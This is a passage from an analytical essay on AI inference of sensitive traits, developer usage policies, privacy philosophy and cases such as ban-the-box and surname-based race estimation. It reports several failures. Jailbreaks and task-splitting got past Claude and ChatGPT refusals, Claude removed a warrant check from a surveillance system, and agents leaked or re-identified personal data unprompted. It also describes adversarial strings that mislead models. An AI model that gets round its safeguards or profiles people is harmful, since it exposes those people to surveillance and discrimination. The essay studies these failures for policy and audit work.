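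OpenAI's ban on inferring sensitive attributes is close to an information rule, because it applies however the customer got the data. Anthropic's ban on unmasking people is a use rule, because it depends on the user's aim. Anthropic's ban on tracking also covers the "analysis of previously collected data", so a customer who lawfully bought a woman's location records still may not use Claude to follow her movements without her consent. Anthropic's policy allows uses such as aggregated analysis and journalism, as long as they don't serve a forbidden purpose.

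Developers also issue narrower rules for particular products and customers. Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* forbids using agents to profile people based on sensitive characteristics, or to operate face recognition software or websites. OpenAI's *Complying with the EU AI Act's prohibited practices requirements* reminds customers that the Act's ban on social scoring covers scores based on inferred characteristics as well as observed behaviour.

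Both companies can make exceptions for governments. Anthropic may tailor its restrictions in a government contract if it judges the safeguards adequate. OpenAI requires its approval for intelligence and police work and grants exceptions case by case. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed that a developer may be unable to check whether a government customer follows the terms.

### How often models refuse

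In *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, Hussain (2026) tested whether ChatGPT's public website would help with surveillance tasks such as profiling individuals, planning covert monitoring and writing code for face recognition. Between March and May 2026, ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of 55 requests in plain language and with 40 of 55 others that used jailbreaks, wordings designed to get round refusals. The two sets described different tasks, so the gap doesn't measure how much the jailbreaks helped. Hussain chose the requests to bring out a range of harmful answers, so the figures also don't show how often ChatGPT would help with surveillance requests in general.

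Some requests for barred inferences look too ordinary to refuse. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) report in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* that models rarely refuse to guess a writer's age or city. Unmasking an anonymous account can likewise involve only ordinary-looking tasks, such as summarising profiles and comparing texts. Lermen and colleagues therefore expect refusals to give only some protection, and suggest that providers also monitor how people use their models.

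An agent can identify someone even when nobody has asked it to. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave agents anonymised records and a second source that shared some details with those records. With only a harmless analysis task to do, Claude 4.5 linked the records to the right person in 16 of 20 cases. When the researchers explicitly asked for re-identification, GPT-5 succeeded in 19 of 20. An instruction to protect privacy suppressed the linking but made the agents worse at the analysis. Both models are now more than a year old.

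### Telling the wrong person

Other tests check whether an agent passes information to someone who shouldn't have it. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) describes a standard that allows a disclosure only if it is appropriate for the recipient and necessary for the user's task. For example, an agent with permission to read a customer's postal address may include it in a delivery order but not in a question to product support.

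Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCIScope*, ran 12 agents on 936 tasks involving email, documents and other applications. Depending on the agent, something leaked in 32.5% to 94.4% of tasks, and agents that were good at finishing tasks were not necessarily good at avoiding leaks. *CI-Work* (2026) tested assistants inside companies and found violation rates from 15.8% to 50.9%. The two sets of rates aren't comparable, because they depend heavily on how many secrets the testers plant and how tempting those secrets are to disclose. In *Got a Secret?* (2026), agents became more likely to disclose sensitive details after seeing other agents do so.

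### A doctor and an employer ask the same question

Suppose a doctor asks an AI model what it suggests that a patient has been tired for weeks, feels sick in the mornings and has gone off coffee. A manager who has read the same complaints in a worker's messages to a colleague asks the same question. The model should tell both of them that pregnancy is one likely explanation. The doctor needs that answer to treat her patient, but the manager could use it to pass the worker over for promotion.

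Refusal training can't reliably distinguish a manager's request from a doctor's, because both can list the same symptoms and the manager can leave out how he learned of them. If asked, he can claim to be a doctor. A filter has the same difficulty.

The policies distinguish the doctor from the manager. Anthropic allows its models to help with a diagnosis if a qualified person reviews the result before a patient relies on it and the patient is told that AI was involved. It also allows them to help evaluate workers, under similar conditions, but forbids monitoring someone's communications without consent. OpenAI's ban on inferring sensitive attributes clearly covers the manager. Read literally, it could also cover the doctor, although other parts of the policy evidently allow for medical use under human supervision.

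To apply these rules, a control needs information from outside the conversation. A hospital could offer the model only through staff accounts and let each doctor open only her own patients' records. The manager's company could block its assistant from searching any staff messages. Either measure works better than asking the model to judge a stranger's honesty, but the manager can still copy the messages into a public chatbot on his phone.

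The public chatbot could check its users' identities. PPC Land's *Anthropic's new privacy policy adds biometric checks to Claude accounts* reports that Anthropic's policy for consumer accounts has allowed for biometric identity verification since July 2026. Such checks protect some people's privacy by collecting sensitive data about others. They also establish only who users are, not why they are asking. A doctor who runs a practice is also an employer, and if she asks about her receptionist's symptoms as an employer, her purpose is barred even though her medical licence is genuine.

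If a developer blocks questions that could elicit barred inferences, most of the refusals may be mistakes, because most people who ask such questions have a good reason. Suppose a chatbot receives 100,000 questions a day about what some symptoms suggest, and 100 of them come from people prying into someone else's health. A filter that blocks 90% of the prying questions and 2% of the rest would stop 90 prying questions and 1,998 legitimate ones. About 96% of its refusals would be mistakes, many of them affecting people worried about their own health.

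### Removing the clues before anyone reads them

People can also protect themselves by changing what they write. Yan and colleagues built a tool that does this automatically. One model guesses a trait of the writer, as an attacker would, and explains which parts of the text revealed it, while the software separately identifies the words that most influenced the guess. Another model then rewrites those parts, and the process repeats. The tool might reduce the "hook turn" post to a complaint about waiting at a junction, which could come from almost any city.

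On a set of artificial comments, rewriting cut GPT-4o's correct guesses from 71.2% to 26.7%. An earlier rewriting method did about as well, at 25.7%. With a smaller model as the attacker, the protection varied greatly by trait:

| Trait | Correct guesses, original text | Correct guesses, rewritten text |
|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 83.8% | 15.0% |
| Location | 73.6% | 6.9% |
| Occupation | 51.1% | 17.0% |
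| Relationship status | 57.1% | 28.6% |
| Age | 36.4% | 23.6% |
| Sex | 79.3% | 52.8% |
| Income | 51.3% | 41.3% |
| Education | 16.0% | 14.7% |

Yan and colleagues see sex and income as weak points, since an attacker choosing among few options will often guess right. But if the writers were evenly divided by sex, the model's 52.8% accuracy was close to chance, so the rewriting had removed most of the clues. Income is a real weakness, because the model's accuracy fell by only ten percentage points.

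Rewriting also changes what people meant to say. A model that judged rewritten texts on meaning, readability and invented content gave them 86.7 out of 100 when GPT-4o rewrote them and 80.8 when the older GPT-3.5 did. Using a large commercial model also usually means sending its provider the text the writer wants to protect. A small model on the writer's own computer avoids this, but *Look Twice before You Leap* (2025) warns that repeated rewriting by small models can leave a text useless. *GRASP* (2026) tries to solve this problem by training a small model to rewrite, to play the attacker and to judge how much meaning survives. *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (2026) proposes hiding only the details that the writer's purpose doesn't require. For example, a patient's message to a doctor would still describe her symptoms but leave out the name of her town.

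Yan and colleagues also tried keeping the text unchanged and adding a short string of characters that makes a model refuse to analyse it. Correct guesses fell below 7% on four models whose parameters anyone can download. The software that finds the string needs detailed access to a model, which companies such as OpenAI don't fully give. However, strings found on one model often worked on similar ones. An attacker who notices the string can presumably delete it.

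One model, Qwen2.5, tended to answer anyway, so the researchers looked for strings that would push it towards a wrong answer. Its accuracy fell from 57.5% to 10.3%. A wrong answer gives the person who wrote the text a false profile instead of an accurate one, and an insurer or employer may act on either.

These methods protect only text the writer hasn't yet published. They don't protect her old posts, her purchase records or what other people write about her.

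### Operators who want the inference

Persistent users can often get round refusals. In one case Anthropic describes, Claude refused to produce a weekly report for Chinese officials on suppressing unrest, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for "control". Anthropic concedes that its safeguards "did not perform uniformly". Claude also refused when two Iranian units openly asked it to profile people, but it helped with much of the software they used for surveillance. It refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from another Iranian user, who then had more success by splitting the work into small tasks across separate sessions.

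Anyone who has a model's parameters can run it without filters or logs, and can train it further until it stops refusing. Further training similarly undid one of the safeguards that O'Brien and colleagues tested. The developer's licence may forbid profiling, but the developer won't see a breach.

Someone who was probably a consultant to Mali's state intelligence service used Claude to build a system for monitoring about 25 million SIM cards. One component uses a language model to write a dossier on any phone number. At this person's request, Claude removed the component's warrant requirement. Anthropic banned the account, but the ban didn't affect the finished system because it runs on local models in Mali.

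Many operators have no reason to install a control. A retailer that scores its customers for pregnancy has built its model to make that inference, and refusal training in another company's chatbot does not affect it. Only a law, or a customer who finds out and objects, can stop the retailer. Even a legal duty to control outputs, such as the one in the EU's draft Digital Omnibus, is effective only if someone can check that the control exists and works.

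### What an auditor would have to check

An auditor should test the product that people use, with its filters, instructions and connected files. Hussain notes that researchers who query a model through its programming interface may miss how the public website behaves. The auditor must also read the full answers, because ChatGPT sometimes stated a refusal and then supplied detailed instructions or working code.

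Testing each task only once can miss leaks. When Guo and colleagues ran every task five times, the share that leaked rose by 4 to 19 percentage points. Searching for forbidden words can also miss leaks, because a reply can reveal a secret without stating it, as the assistants' replies did in *InferPriv*.

To check that the control distinguishes the doctor from the manager, the auditor could submit the same symptoms through a hospital account and a personnel department's account. The control passes if the doctor gets a useful answer and the manager doesn't. If the auditor tested only the manager's account, a system that refuses everybody would also pass.

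The auditor should also look for inferences that nobody requested. *DAIQ* (2025) asks models questions that contain no hint of who wrote them and measures how often the model assigns the writer a sex or other demographic trait anyway. The ideal rate is zero. Ko and colleagues' results suggest also testing whether an agent puts names to anonymous records while doing routine office tasks.

Tests show what a control can do, but an auditor needs logs to find out whether it was on. The log should record who made each request, which files the model opened, what it answered and which settings applied at the time. It should also record who changed those settings, since in Mali the warrant check remained in the design but was off by default. The operator must not be able to edit the log. Access to the log should also be limited, because it will contain every sensitive question and answer.

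Even a complete log covers only one system. If the manager pasted the worker's messages into a chatbot on his own phone, his company's records would show at most that he had opened the messages.

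## Is it laundering to infer what may not be collected?

The word "laundering" fits some government purchases of data but fits most inference poorly. A broker can sell an agency the same records that the law forbids a phone company to sell it. A retailer that infers pregnancy from its own receipts removes no restriction, because none applied to the receipts. The inference may still defeat the purpose of a rule against asking for the same information, which is what critics of inference usually object to.

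### What the charge requires

A drug dealer launders money by passing it through a restaurant's till, so that he can spend his profits as if they came from diners. The comparison with data works only if a restriction applied to the data, some step removed that restriction, and somebody ends up with the benefit the restriction denied them.

In the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *The need for FISA Section 702 reform is greater than ever*, Elizabeth Goitein and Hannah James, lawyers at the Brennan Center for Justice, make the laundering charge against government purchases of data. They point out that the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 forbids phone and internet companies from selling sensitive customer data to government agencies, but does not address digital data brokers, which barely existed at the time. A phone company can therefore sell the data to a broker, which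 can sell it to an agency. Goitein and James call the data "effectively laundered through a middleman". This arrangement meets all three conditions.

The laundering charge is weaker for location data that brokers gather from apps and advertising auctions, because the 1986 act never covered most app makers. For this data the critics rely on *Carpenter*, which government lawyers read as applying only when the government compels a company to hand over records. If those lawyers are right, no restriction applied to a willing seller, so the sale did not remove one. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also wants the government to need a warrant for such purchases, but in *The AI Policy Questions in the Underlying Issues of the Anthropic-Pentagon Case* (2026) she writes of a "data broker loophole". "Loophole" is the better word here, because "laundering" implies that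 somebody broke a rule.

The term "laundering" also fits a company that trains a model on unlawfully obtained data, deletes the data and keeps the model. Clarifai wanted OkCupid's photos to improve its face recognition. If it had deleted only the photos, it would have kept that improvement. The benefit would have changed form, as the dealer's does when he puts banknotes into a restaurant and takes out profits. How well the term fits depends on how much the unlawful data contributed to the model. Calling a model laundered is a stretch if only one-millionth of its training text was unlawfully obtained.

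An employer that isn't allowed to ask applicants about pregnancy, and runs a model on their public posts instead, doesn't meet the first condition, because no restriction applied to the posts. The employer has followed the letter of the rule and still got roughly the information it may not ask for, which tax lawyers would call avoidance. Whether that matters depends on why the rule exists. The inference defeats the rule if legislators wanted to keep employers from knowing about pregnancies, but not if they only wanted to spare women an intrusive question.

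### Silence that no longer protects

Some philosophers think a person can keep a right over a fact even after publishing the data that reveals it. Rumbold and Wilson's *Privacy Rights and Public Information* begins with Samaritans Radar, an app that a British and Irish suicide-prevention charity launched in 2014. It monitored the public tweets of everyone a user followed and alerted the user to signs of distress or suicidal thoughts. But someone who publicly tweets that she can't sleep has not chosen to tell her followers that she may be suicidal.

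*Inferences and the Right to Privacy* (Mainz, 2022) sets out Rumbold and Wilson's argument to attack it. Rumbold and Wilson hold that people give up a privacy right only when they intend to. In their example, a famous actress called Annabel posts her DNA online to encourage others to donate theirs to research. A researcher infers from it that she has a rare genetic disorder and tells the newspapers. Annabel meant to publish her DNA but not her diagnosis, so on their view the researcher has violated her right to privacy. James Watson would have an even stronger claim, since he knew what his APOE gene might reveal and deliberately withheld it.

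Lauritz Munch, another philosopher whom Mainz discusses, sees no privacy-related reason to treat learning a fact about someone by statistics differently from learning it with an X-ray device.

A different argument starts from the people who did agree to share their data. Barocas and Nissenbaum (2014), in *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections*, explain how Target built its pregnancy score. Target knew that a small share of its customers were pregnant because they had signed up for its baby shower registry. Its analysts found what was distinctive about these women's shopping and looked for the same purchases in everyone else's records. Target could then infer which other customers were likely pregnant, even though they had not told the company.

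Barocas and Nissenbaum use the phrase "tyranny of the minority" for the way a few people's consent to share their data lets a company infer the same information about everyone who resembles them. As the volunteers come closer to a representative sample, any one person's refusal protects her less, until the company has no need to ask her. Removing names doesn't prevent this either, because a company that can't match someone to her medical file may still be able to infer her illness from details it can easily see.

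Barocas and Nissenbaum recommend learning from medicine, where an ethics board judges whether a study is acceptable before anyone receives a consent form. In commerce, almost any practice becomes permissible once people have consented or the company has removed their names. Barocas and Nissenbaum would keep consent and anonymization but have society decide directly which uses of data are legitimate.

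In *Information Privacy and the Inference Economy* (2022), the law professor Alicia Solow-Niederman argues that privacy law has the wrong focus because it protects personal, identifiable records, while machine learning combines many people's data into patterns that identify nobody and applies those patterns to people who may never have been in the data. The law therefore overlooks what she calls "information that might be about you". *Valuing Social Data* (2023) points out that the data need not even describe human activity.

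Paul Ohm, also a law professor, reviewed her article for Jotwell and compares it with Salomé Viljoen's work, which draws attention to the ties between people with similar data. Solow-Niederman also draws attention to companies that process data about people they have never dealt with, such as Clearview AI. It copied millions of photos from sites such as Facebook and LinkedIn to build a face recognition service for police. A law that relies on consent can't do much about Clearview, because the people in the photos have no relationship with it. Solow-Niederman suggests that regulators could examine mergers that give such companies more computing power, and act against websites that forbid copying but fail to stop it.

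A further obstacle in the United States is that a person must show a concrete injury to sue in federal court. According to *Your Digital Doppelgänger* (2026), an inference can affect what happens to people without producing a clear moment of harm that a judge would recognise.

These are good reasons to think that limits on collection leave people exposed, but they don't by themselves prove that whoever draws the inference has done wrong. Barocas and Nissenbaum explain why a pregnant customer's silence doesn't keep her pregnancy secret. Someone could accept their explanation and still think Target was entitled to guess. To show that Target wronged her, a critic needs something like Rumbold and Wilson's claim that she has a right over the fact itself.

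### The freedom to draw conclusions

Mainz denies that she has such a right. Under his "Inference Principle", anyone who has obtained information legitimately may infer whatever they like from it without violating anyone's right to privacy. In his example, Jones tells his neighbour Tim about his pickup truck. Tim trains a model on public databases, finds that owners of that truck very often vote Republican, and concludes that Jones probably does too. Jones would rather Tim didn't know, but Mainz sees no step at which Tim wronged him, since Jones told him about the truck, the databases were public, and Tim inferred the rest.

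Mainz borrows from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that a distribution of property is just if it arose through just steps from a just starting point. Mainz also relies on Judith Jarvis Thomson's claim that people can violate someone's privacy by how they look or listen, but not merely by knowing something about that person. Orin Kerr's view that police may freely analyse evidence they lawfully hold has a similar structure to Mainz's argument.

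Rumbold and Wilson concede that their view has an awkward result. If Sherlock Holmes meets Annabel at a party and deduces her illness from her anecdotes, he infringes her right by making the effort to work it out, even if he tells nobody. Mainz adds that, on this view, if Tim already knows what the truck implies and can't help drawing the conclusion, he has at least some duty to look away when Jones drives up, or to put his fingers in his ears.

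This argument is persuasive about neighbours and dinner guests but much less so about companies, partly because of what Mainz concedes. His principle covers only information obtained legitimately, and he is willing to grant that much of the data behind real inferences was obtained illegitimately. In a footnote he considers someone who asks for facts knowing that the other person doesn't realise what those facts reveal and wouldn't want it known. He allows that this may be deception, in which case the principle would not apply. A retailer seems to do much the same thing when it offers a loyalty card partly to learn things its customers would never tell it.

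The principle also applies only to the inference, so it does not excuse the researcher who went to the newspapers about Annabel or an insurer that raised her premium.

Another defence is that an inference can be wrong, so whoever makes it does not have the barred fact. In the earlier example of a rare medical condition, a flag from the model meant a 27% chance of being ill. It is fair to say that such a flag is not a copy of a medical record, but that is a poor reason to leave it unregulated. Barocas and Nissenbaum observe that once organisations are confident enough to act on uncertain inferences, the threat to privacy is as serious as re-identification. Healthy people who lose a job over a false flag are worse off than if the employer had asked about their health.

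### Is a conclusion speech?

In 2011 Ohm suggested that governments might one day regulate inferences. Technology Liberation Front's *The Problem with Paul Ohm's Suggestion to Regulate Inferences to Protect Privacy* (2011) replied that a clear standard separating permitted from forbidden inferences would be quite difficult to write, and that such regulation could conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. It cited the law professor Eugene Volokh's 2000 argument that a right to control information about oneself amounts to a right to stop other people from speaking. Ohm later described the reaction as "characteristically overheated".

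*Is Data Speech?* argues more broadly that the First Amendment protects raw information as well as opinion. One of its examples is the Pentagon Papers, a leaked Defense Department history of the Vietnam War that the Supreme Court allowed The New York Times to publish. The documents mattered partly because readers would infer from them that President Johnson had deceived the public.

The leading case is *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011). Pharmacies in Vermont sold records of which drugs each doctor prescribed, with patients' names removed. Data companies analysed them so that drug makers' sales staff could tailor their pitch to each doctor. Vermont prohibited pharmacies from selling the records for marketing, and drug makers from using them that way, unless the doctor consented. The Supreme Court struck the law down by six votes to three.

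Justice Kennedy wrote that there was a strong argument for treating the records as speech, though the Court did not need to decide that. Vermont lost mainly because it let researchers and others use the same records and barred only marketers, whose message it disliked. Kennedy added that the state would have had a stronger case if it had allowed disclosure in only a few well-justified circumstances, as HIPAA does. Justice Breyer, dissenting, considered the law ordinary business regulation.

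Under *Sorrell*, some limits on inference are more open to First Amendment challenge than others. Washington's health data law requires consent for nearly any purpose the customer did not ask for, so it resembles the broad kind of rule Kennedy approved of. A law that banned inferring pregnancy only for advertising would look more like Vermont's, though it would restrict less. A law against setting insurance premiums by inferred pregnancy should be safer than either, because it regulates a price instead of a message. The Court did not consider a company that draws a conclusion and keeps it to itself, which is harder to call speech because nobody hears it.

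### Judging by the harm

In *Data Is What Data Does* (2024), the American privacy scholar Daniel Solove argues that the law should stop distinguishing sensitive data from ordinary data. Because companies can infer sensitive facts from ordinary data, he says, the protected categories end up covering nearly all data. He would instead set protections in proportion to the harm and risk that come from collecting, using or sharing the data.

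Aggarwal (2024) reaches a similar position by considering the benefits of inference. The same inference may hurt or help someone, and nobody can be certain which when a company makes it, so a ban on inference would prevent some good results. She would focus on harmful uses, but accepts that this suits some parts of the economy better than others.

Under this approach, it hardly matters whether "laundering" is the right term. An insurer that charges a woman more because she is pregnant does her the same harm whether it asked her, bought the information or inferred it. The approach also treats Tim as blameless, because he has done nothing to Jones.

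Regulating how inferences are used is less satisfying when the harm is that other people learn something about a person. A gay teenager whose family finds out from an advertisement is harmed, but it is hard to identify a decision that a regulator could reverse. This approach also depends on somebody noticing the harmful use. The right to reasonable inferences that Wachter and Mittelstadt proposed is meant to avoid this by requiring companies to justify risky inferences before using them.

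These positions have been tested in hiring, lending and the census, where American officials or courts stopped someone from asking a question but did not stop them from getting the answer another way.

### Job applications without the conviction question

Many American job application forms have a box for applicants to tick if they have a criminal conviction. "Ban the box" laws remove the question and make employers wait to check for convictions, typically until after an interview or a conditional job offer. Supporters hoped to help people with convictions get interviews. They also expected the laws to narrow the racial gap in employment, since Black men are more likely to have convictions. Sceptics worried that employers would guess which applicants had convictions.

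Agan and Starr (2018), in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, tested this in New Jersey and New York City, where ban-the-box laws took effect in 2015. They sent about 15,000 online applications to shops and restaurants before and after the laws took effect. The applicants were invented young men, with convictions assigned at random. Each business received a pair of applications, one under a distinctively Black name and one under a distinctively white name. Employers that had never asked about convictions served as a comparison group.

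Employers that asked were 63% more likely to call back an applicant without a conviction. Before the laws, white applicants to these employers received 7% more callbacks than similar Black applicants. After the employers removed the box, the gap was 43%. Agan and Starr (2016), in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Statistical Discrimination*, an earlier draft with nearly the same results, break the change down by group:

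| Applicants to employers that removed the box | Called back before | Called back after | Change, less the general rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, with a conviction | 8.4% | 11% | +1.3 points |
| White, with a conviction | 8.8% | 15% | +4.9 points |
| Black, without a conviction | 12.7% | 11% | −3.0 points |
| White, without a conviction | 13.8% | 15% | −0.1 points |

The last column subtracts the 1.3-point rise in callbacks at employers that had never asked about convictions. White men with convictions gained the most, and Black men without convictions lost out as a result. Most likely, employers who could no longer see convictions assumed that Black applicants had them and white applicants didn't.

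Race was a poor basis for guessing who had a conviction. In a national survey of men aged 18 to 25 without a college degree, 29.4% of the Black men and 24.7% of the white men had one. Schooling predicted convictions far better. Among young men without degrees, 43% of those who had taken the GED, an exam that substitutes for finishing high school, had a conviction by age 25, compared with 18% of those with a diploma. Agan and Starr also varied whether applicants listed a GED or a diploma, but employers ignored this and relied on race.

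The guess was also illegal, because the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to treat applicants differently by race, even when statistics support the generalisation. So a rule on use, of the kind Solove's approach would favour, was already in force. It did not prevent the harm, because rejected applicants rarely learn why nobody called them. Agan and Starr suggest that employers could also hide names and addresses from recruiters, but nobody had tested that in this setting.

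The experiment measured callbacks, not jobs, and its conclusions about employers' reasoning rested on the pattern of their replies. *The unintended consequences of "ban the box"* (Doleac and Hansen, 2018) measured employment itself, using 2004 to 2014 data from the Current Population Survey, a monthly government survey, to compare places that adopted ban-the-box laws at different times. After the laws were adopted, Black men aged 25 to 34 without a college degree became 3.4 percentage points less likely to have a job. The fall for similar Hispanic men was 2.3 points, with weaker statistical support. Older Black men without degrees, who are less likely to have recent convictions, became more likely to have a job. This suggests that employers were guessing about convictions and not simply refusing to hire Black men.

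Later work casts doubt on the size of this effect, and perhaps on its existence. *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box* (Burton and Wasser, 2025) corrected errors in the list of laws. The Current Population Survey still gave a similar result, but the much larger American Community Survey showed no detectable effect. The difference between the two was too large to attribute to chance. Doleac and Hansen had already found a much weaker effect in the American Community Survey, which they attributed to a 2008 change in its employment questions.

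In *Ban-the-Box Laws*, Kaestner and Wang (2024) extended the Current Population Survey analysis to 2019, by which time many more of the laws covered private employers. Among young Black men without degrees, the laws were associated with a fall in employment of three to four points up to 2014 and a rise of two points afterwards. The two-point fall over the whole period could easily be chance. Laws covering only state government jobs accounted for the early fall, which they suspect was spurious because it was implausibly large for laws that affect so few jobs. Another possibility they raise is that employers were less selective in the later years because they were short of workers.

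The experiment is good evidence that many employers will replace a barred question with a guess, but nobody has yet established how much this changed who got jobs. Weiss, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *Do ban-the-box policies increase the hiring of applicants with criminal records?*, found signs of guessing later in the process too. They studied 22,946 applications to a Texas medical institution that voluntarily dropped the question in 2014. People with convictions were no more likely than before to receive a conditional offer. Weiss and colleagues think managers may have relied more on personality traits that tend to accompany certain offences. The study had no data on race and no comparison employer.

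This evidence is a problem for both sides of the laundering debate. Employers who guessed at criminal records did not obtain the barred fact, so the defence that an inference is a different thing was correct, but it did not help the men they wrongly suspected. The difficulty for critics who think the interest at stake is in the fact itself is that Black men without convictions would have been better off if employers had known the truth. Doleac and Hansen cite a similar finding that drug tests raised Black employment by 7% to 30% because men who didn't use drugs could prove it.

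The recruiters had only a form to judge from. A model with access to years of someone's posts and purchases might infer convictions more accurately. It would then wrongly flag fewer people but expose more of those the laws were meant to help.

### Estimating a borrower's race

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids lenders to discriminate by race. Its regulations generally also forbid them to ask a car buyer's race, on the theory that a lender who doesn't know can't discriminate on purpose. Mortgage lenders, however, must ask, and if someone applying in person declines to answer, the lender must infer the applicant's race from appearance or surname and record it.

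Because car lenders keep no record of race, a regulator can't simply compare what they charge Black and white customers. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency for consumer lending, therefore estimated race from each borrower's surname and address. The method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines census figures as follows:

P(race | surname, place) = P(race | surname) × P(place | race) ÷ the sum of the same product over all races

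Suppose that 60% of people with a certain surname are Black and 40% are white, and that a neighbourhood is home to three in every million Black Americans and one in every million white Americans. A resident with that surname is Black with probability

(0.6 × 3) ÷ (0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1) = 1.8 ÷ 2.2 = 82%

If the neighbourhood figures were the other way round, the probability would be 0.6 ÷ 1.8, or 33%. The examiner can weight each loan by the borrower's probabilities and compare average interest rates across thousands of loans, without deciding what race anyone is. Many individual errors cancel out, but some don't. The method tends to miss Black borrowers in mostly white neighbourhoods, and if they pay different rates from other Black borrowers, the comparison will be inaccurate.

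In 2013 the bureau and the Justice Department used such estimates to accuse Ally Financial, a large car lender, of letting dealers charge minority customers more. Ally agreed to pay $98 million without admitting wrongdoing. Lenders complained that the method overcounted minority borrowers. The estimates were better suited to detecting a pattern than to deciding which customers should receive compensation, because if 100 people are each given an 82% probability of belonging to a group, about 18 of them will not belong to it.

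By the three conditions, this comes closer to laundering than Target's score does. A rule kept race out of the lenders' files, a formula estimated it, and the examiner benefited from the estimate. Yet it would be odd to call this laundering, because the rule against asking exists to prevent discrimination and the estimate helps to catch it. Laundering should therefore also require that the result defeat the purpose of the restriction. A lender that used the same formula to set its prices would be breaking the act.

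A law that banned inferring race for any purpose would stop both the dishonest lender and the examiner. This supports Solove's view that the use matters more than the type of data. On Mainz's view, both inferences would be equally acceptable and only what follows from them could be wrong. The example counts against that view too, because an estimate of race in a lender's pricing system is hard to keep out of its prices. The example doesn't show how often lenders make such estimates for themselves.

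### Citizenship without the census question

In 2018 the Trump administration decided to ask everyone in the 2020 census whether they were American citizens. It said the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act. States and civil rights groups sued. The Census Bureau's own analysts expected the question to cut responses from households with non-citizens by more than five percentage points, which would mean fewer seats in Congress and less federal money for the places where those households live.

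In *Department of Commerce v. New York*, decided on 27 June 2019, the Supreme Court blocked the citizenship question because the stated reason for it was "contrived". Two weeks later President Trump ordered agencies, in Executive Order 13880, to give the Census Bureau their records instead. Passport, Social Security and immigration files would establish the citizenship of about 90% of the population, and the bureau planned to estimate the rest statistically. President Biden revoked the order in January 2021, before the bureau had published the new figures.

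For most people this was collection by another route, since passport files record citizenship, and inference would have filled the gaps. The order sought from the files what the Court had stopped the president from asking, but it was not laundering, because no restriction barred the government from knowing who is a citizen. The Court held that the Constitution and the census statute allow the question, and objected to the false reason given for it.

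The order also avoided much of the harm the challengers had described, because households would not face a question that might frighten them. The bureau's scientists had already recommended using records, which they expected to cost less and be more accurate, since around 30% of people whom the files listed as non-citizens had told surveys they were citizens. An inference is therefore not always less accurate than a direct answer. The order did not address another objection, that states might use detailed citizenship figures to draw voting districts that ignored non-citizens.

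The use and release of the results matter more here than how officials got them. Federal law bars the Census Bureau from releasing information about identifiable people or using it for anything except statistics, and the order repeated that nobody could use it for immigration enforcement. Huddleston recommends such limits for other government data, so that one agency can't use records collected for a legitimate purpose for an unintended one. If the Department of Homeland Security had received the matched files with names attached, the same records and estimates would have given it a list of people to deport, including some citizens misclassified as noncitizens.
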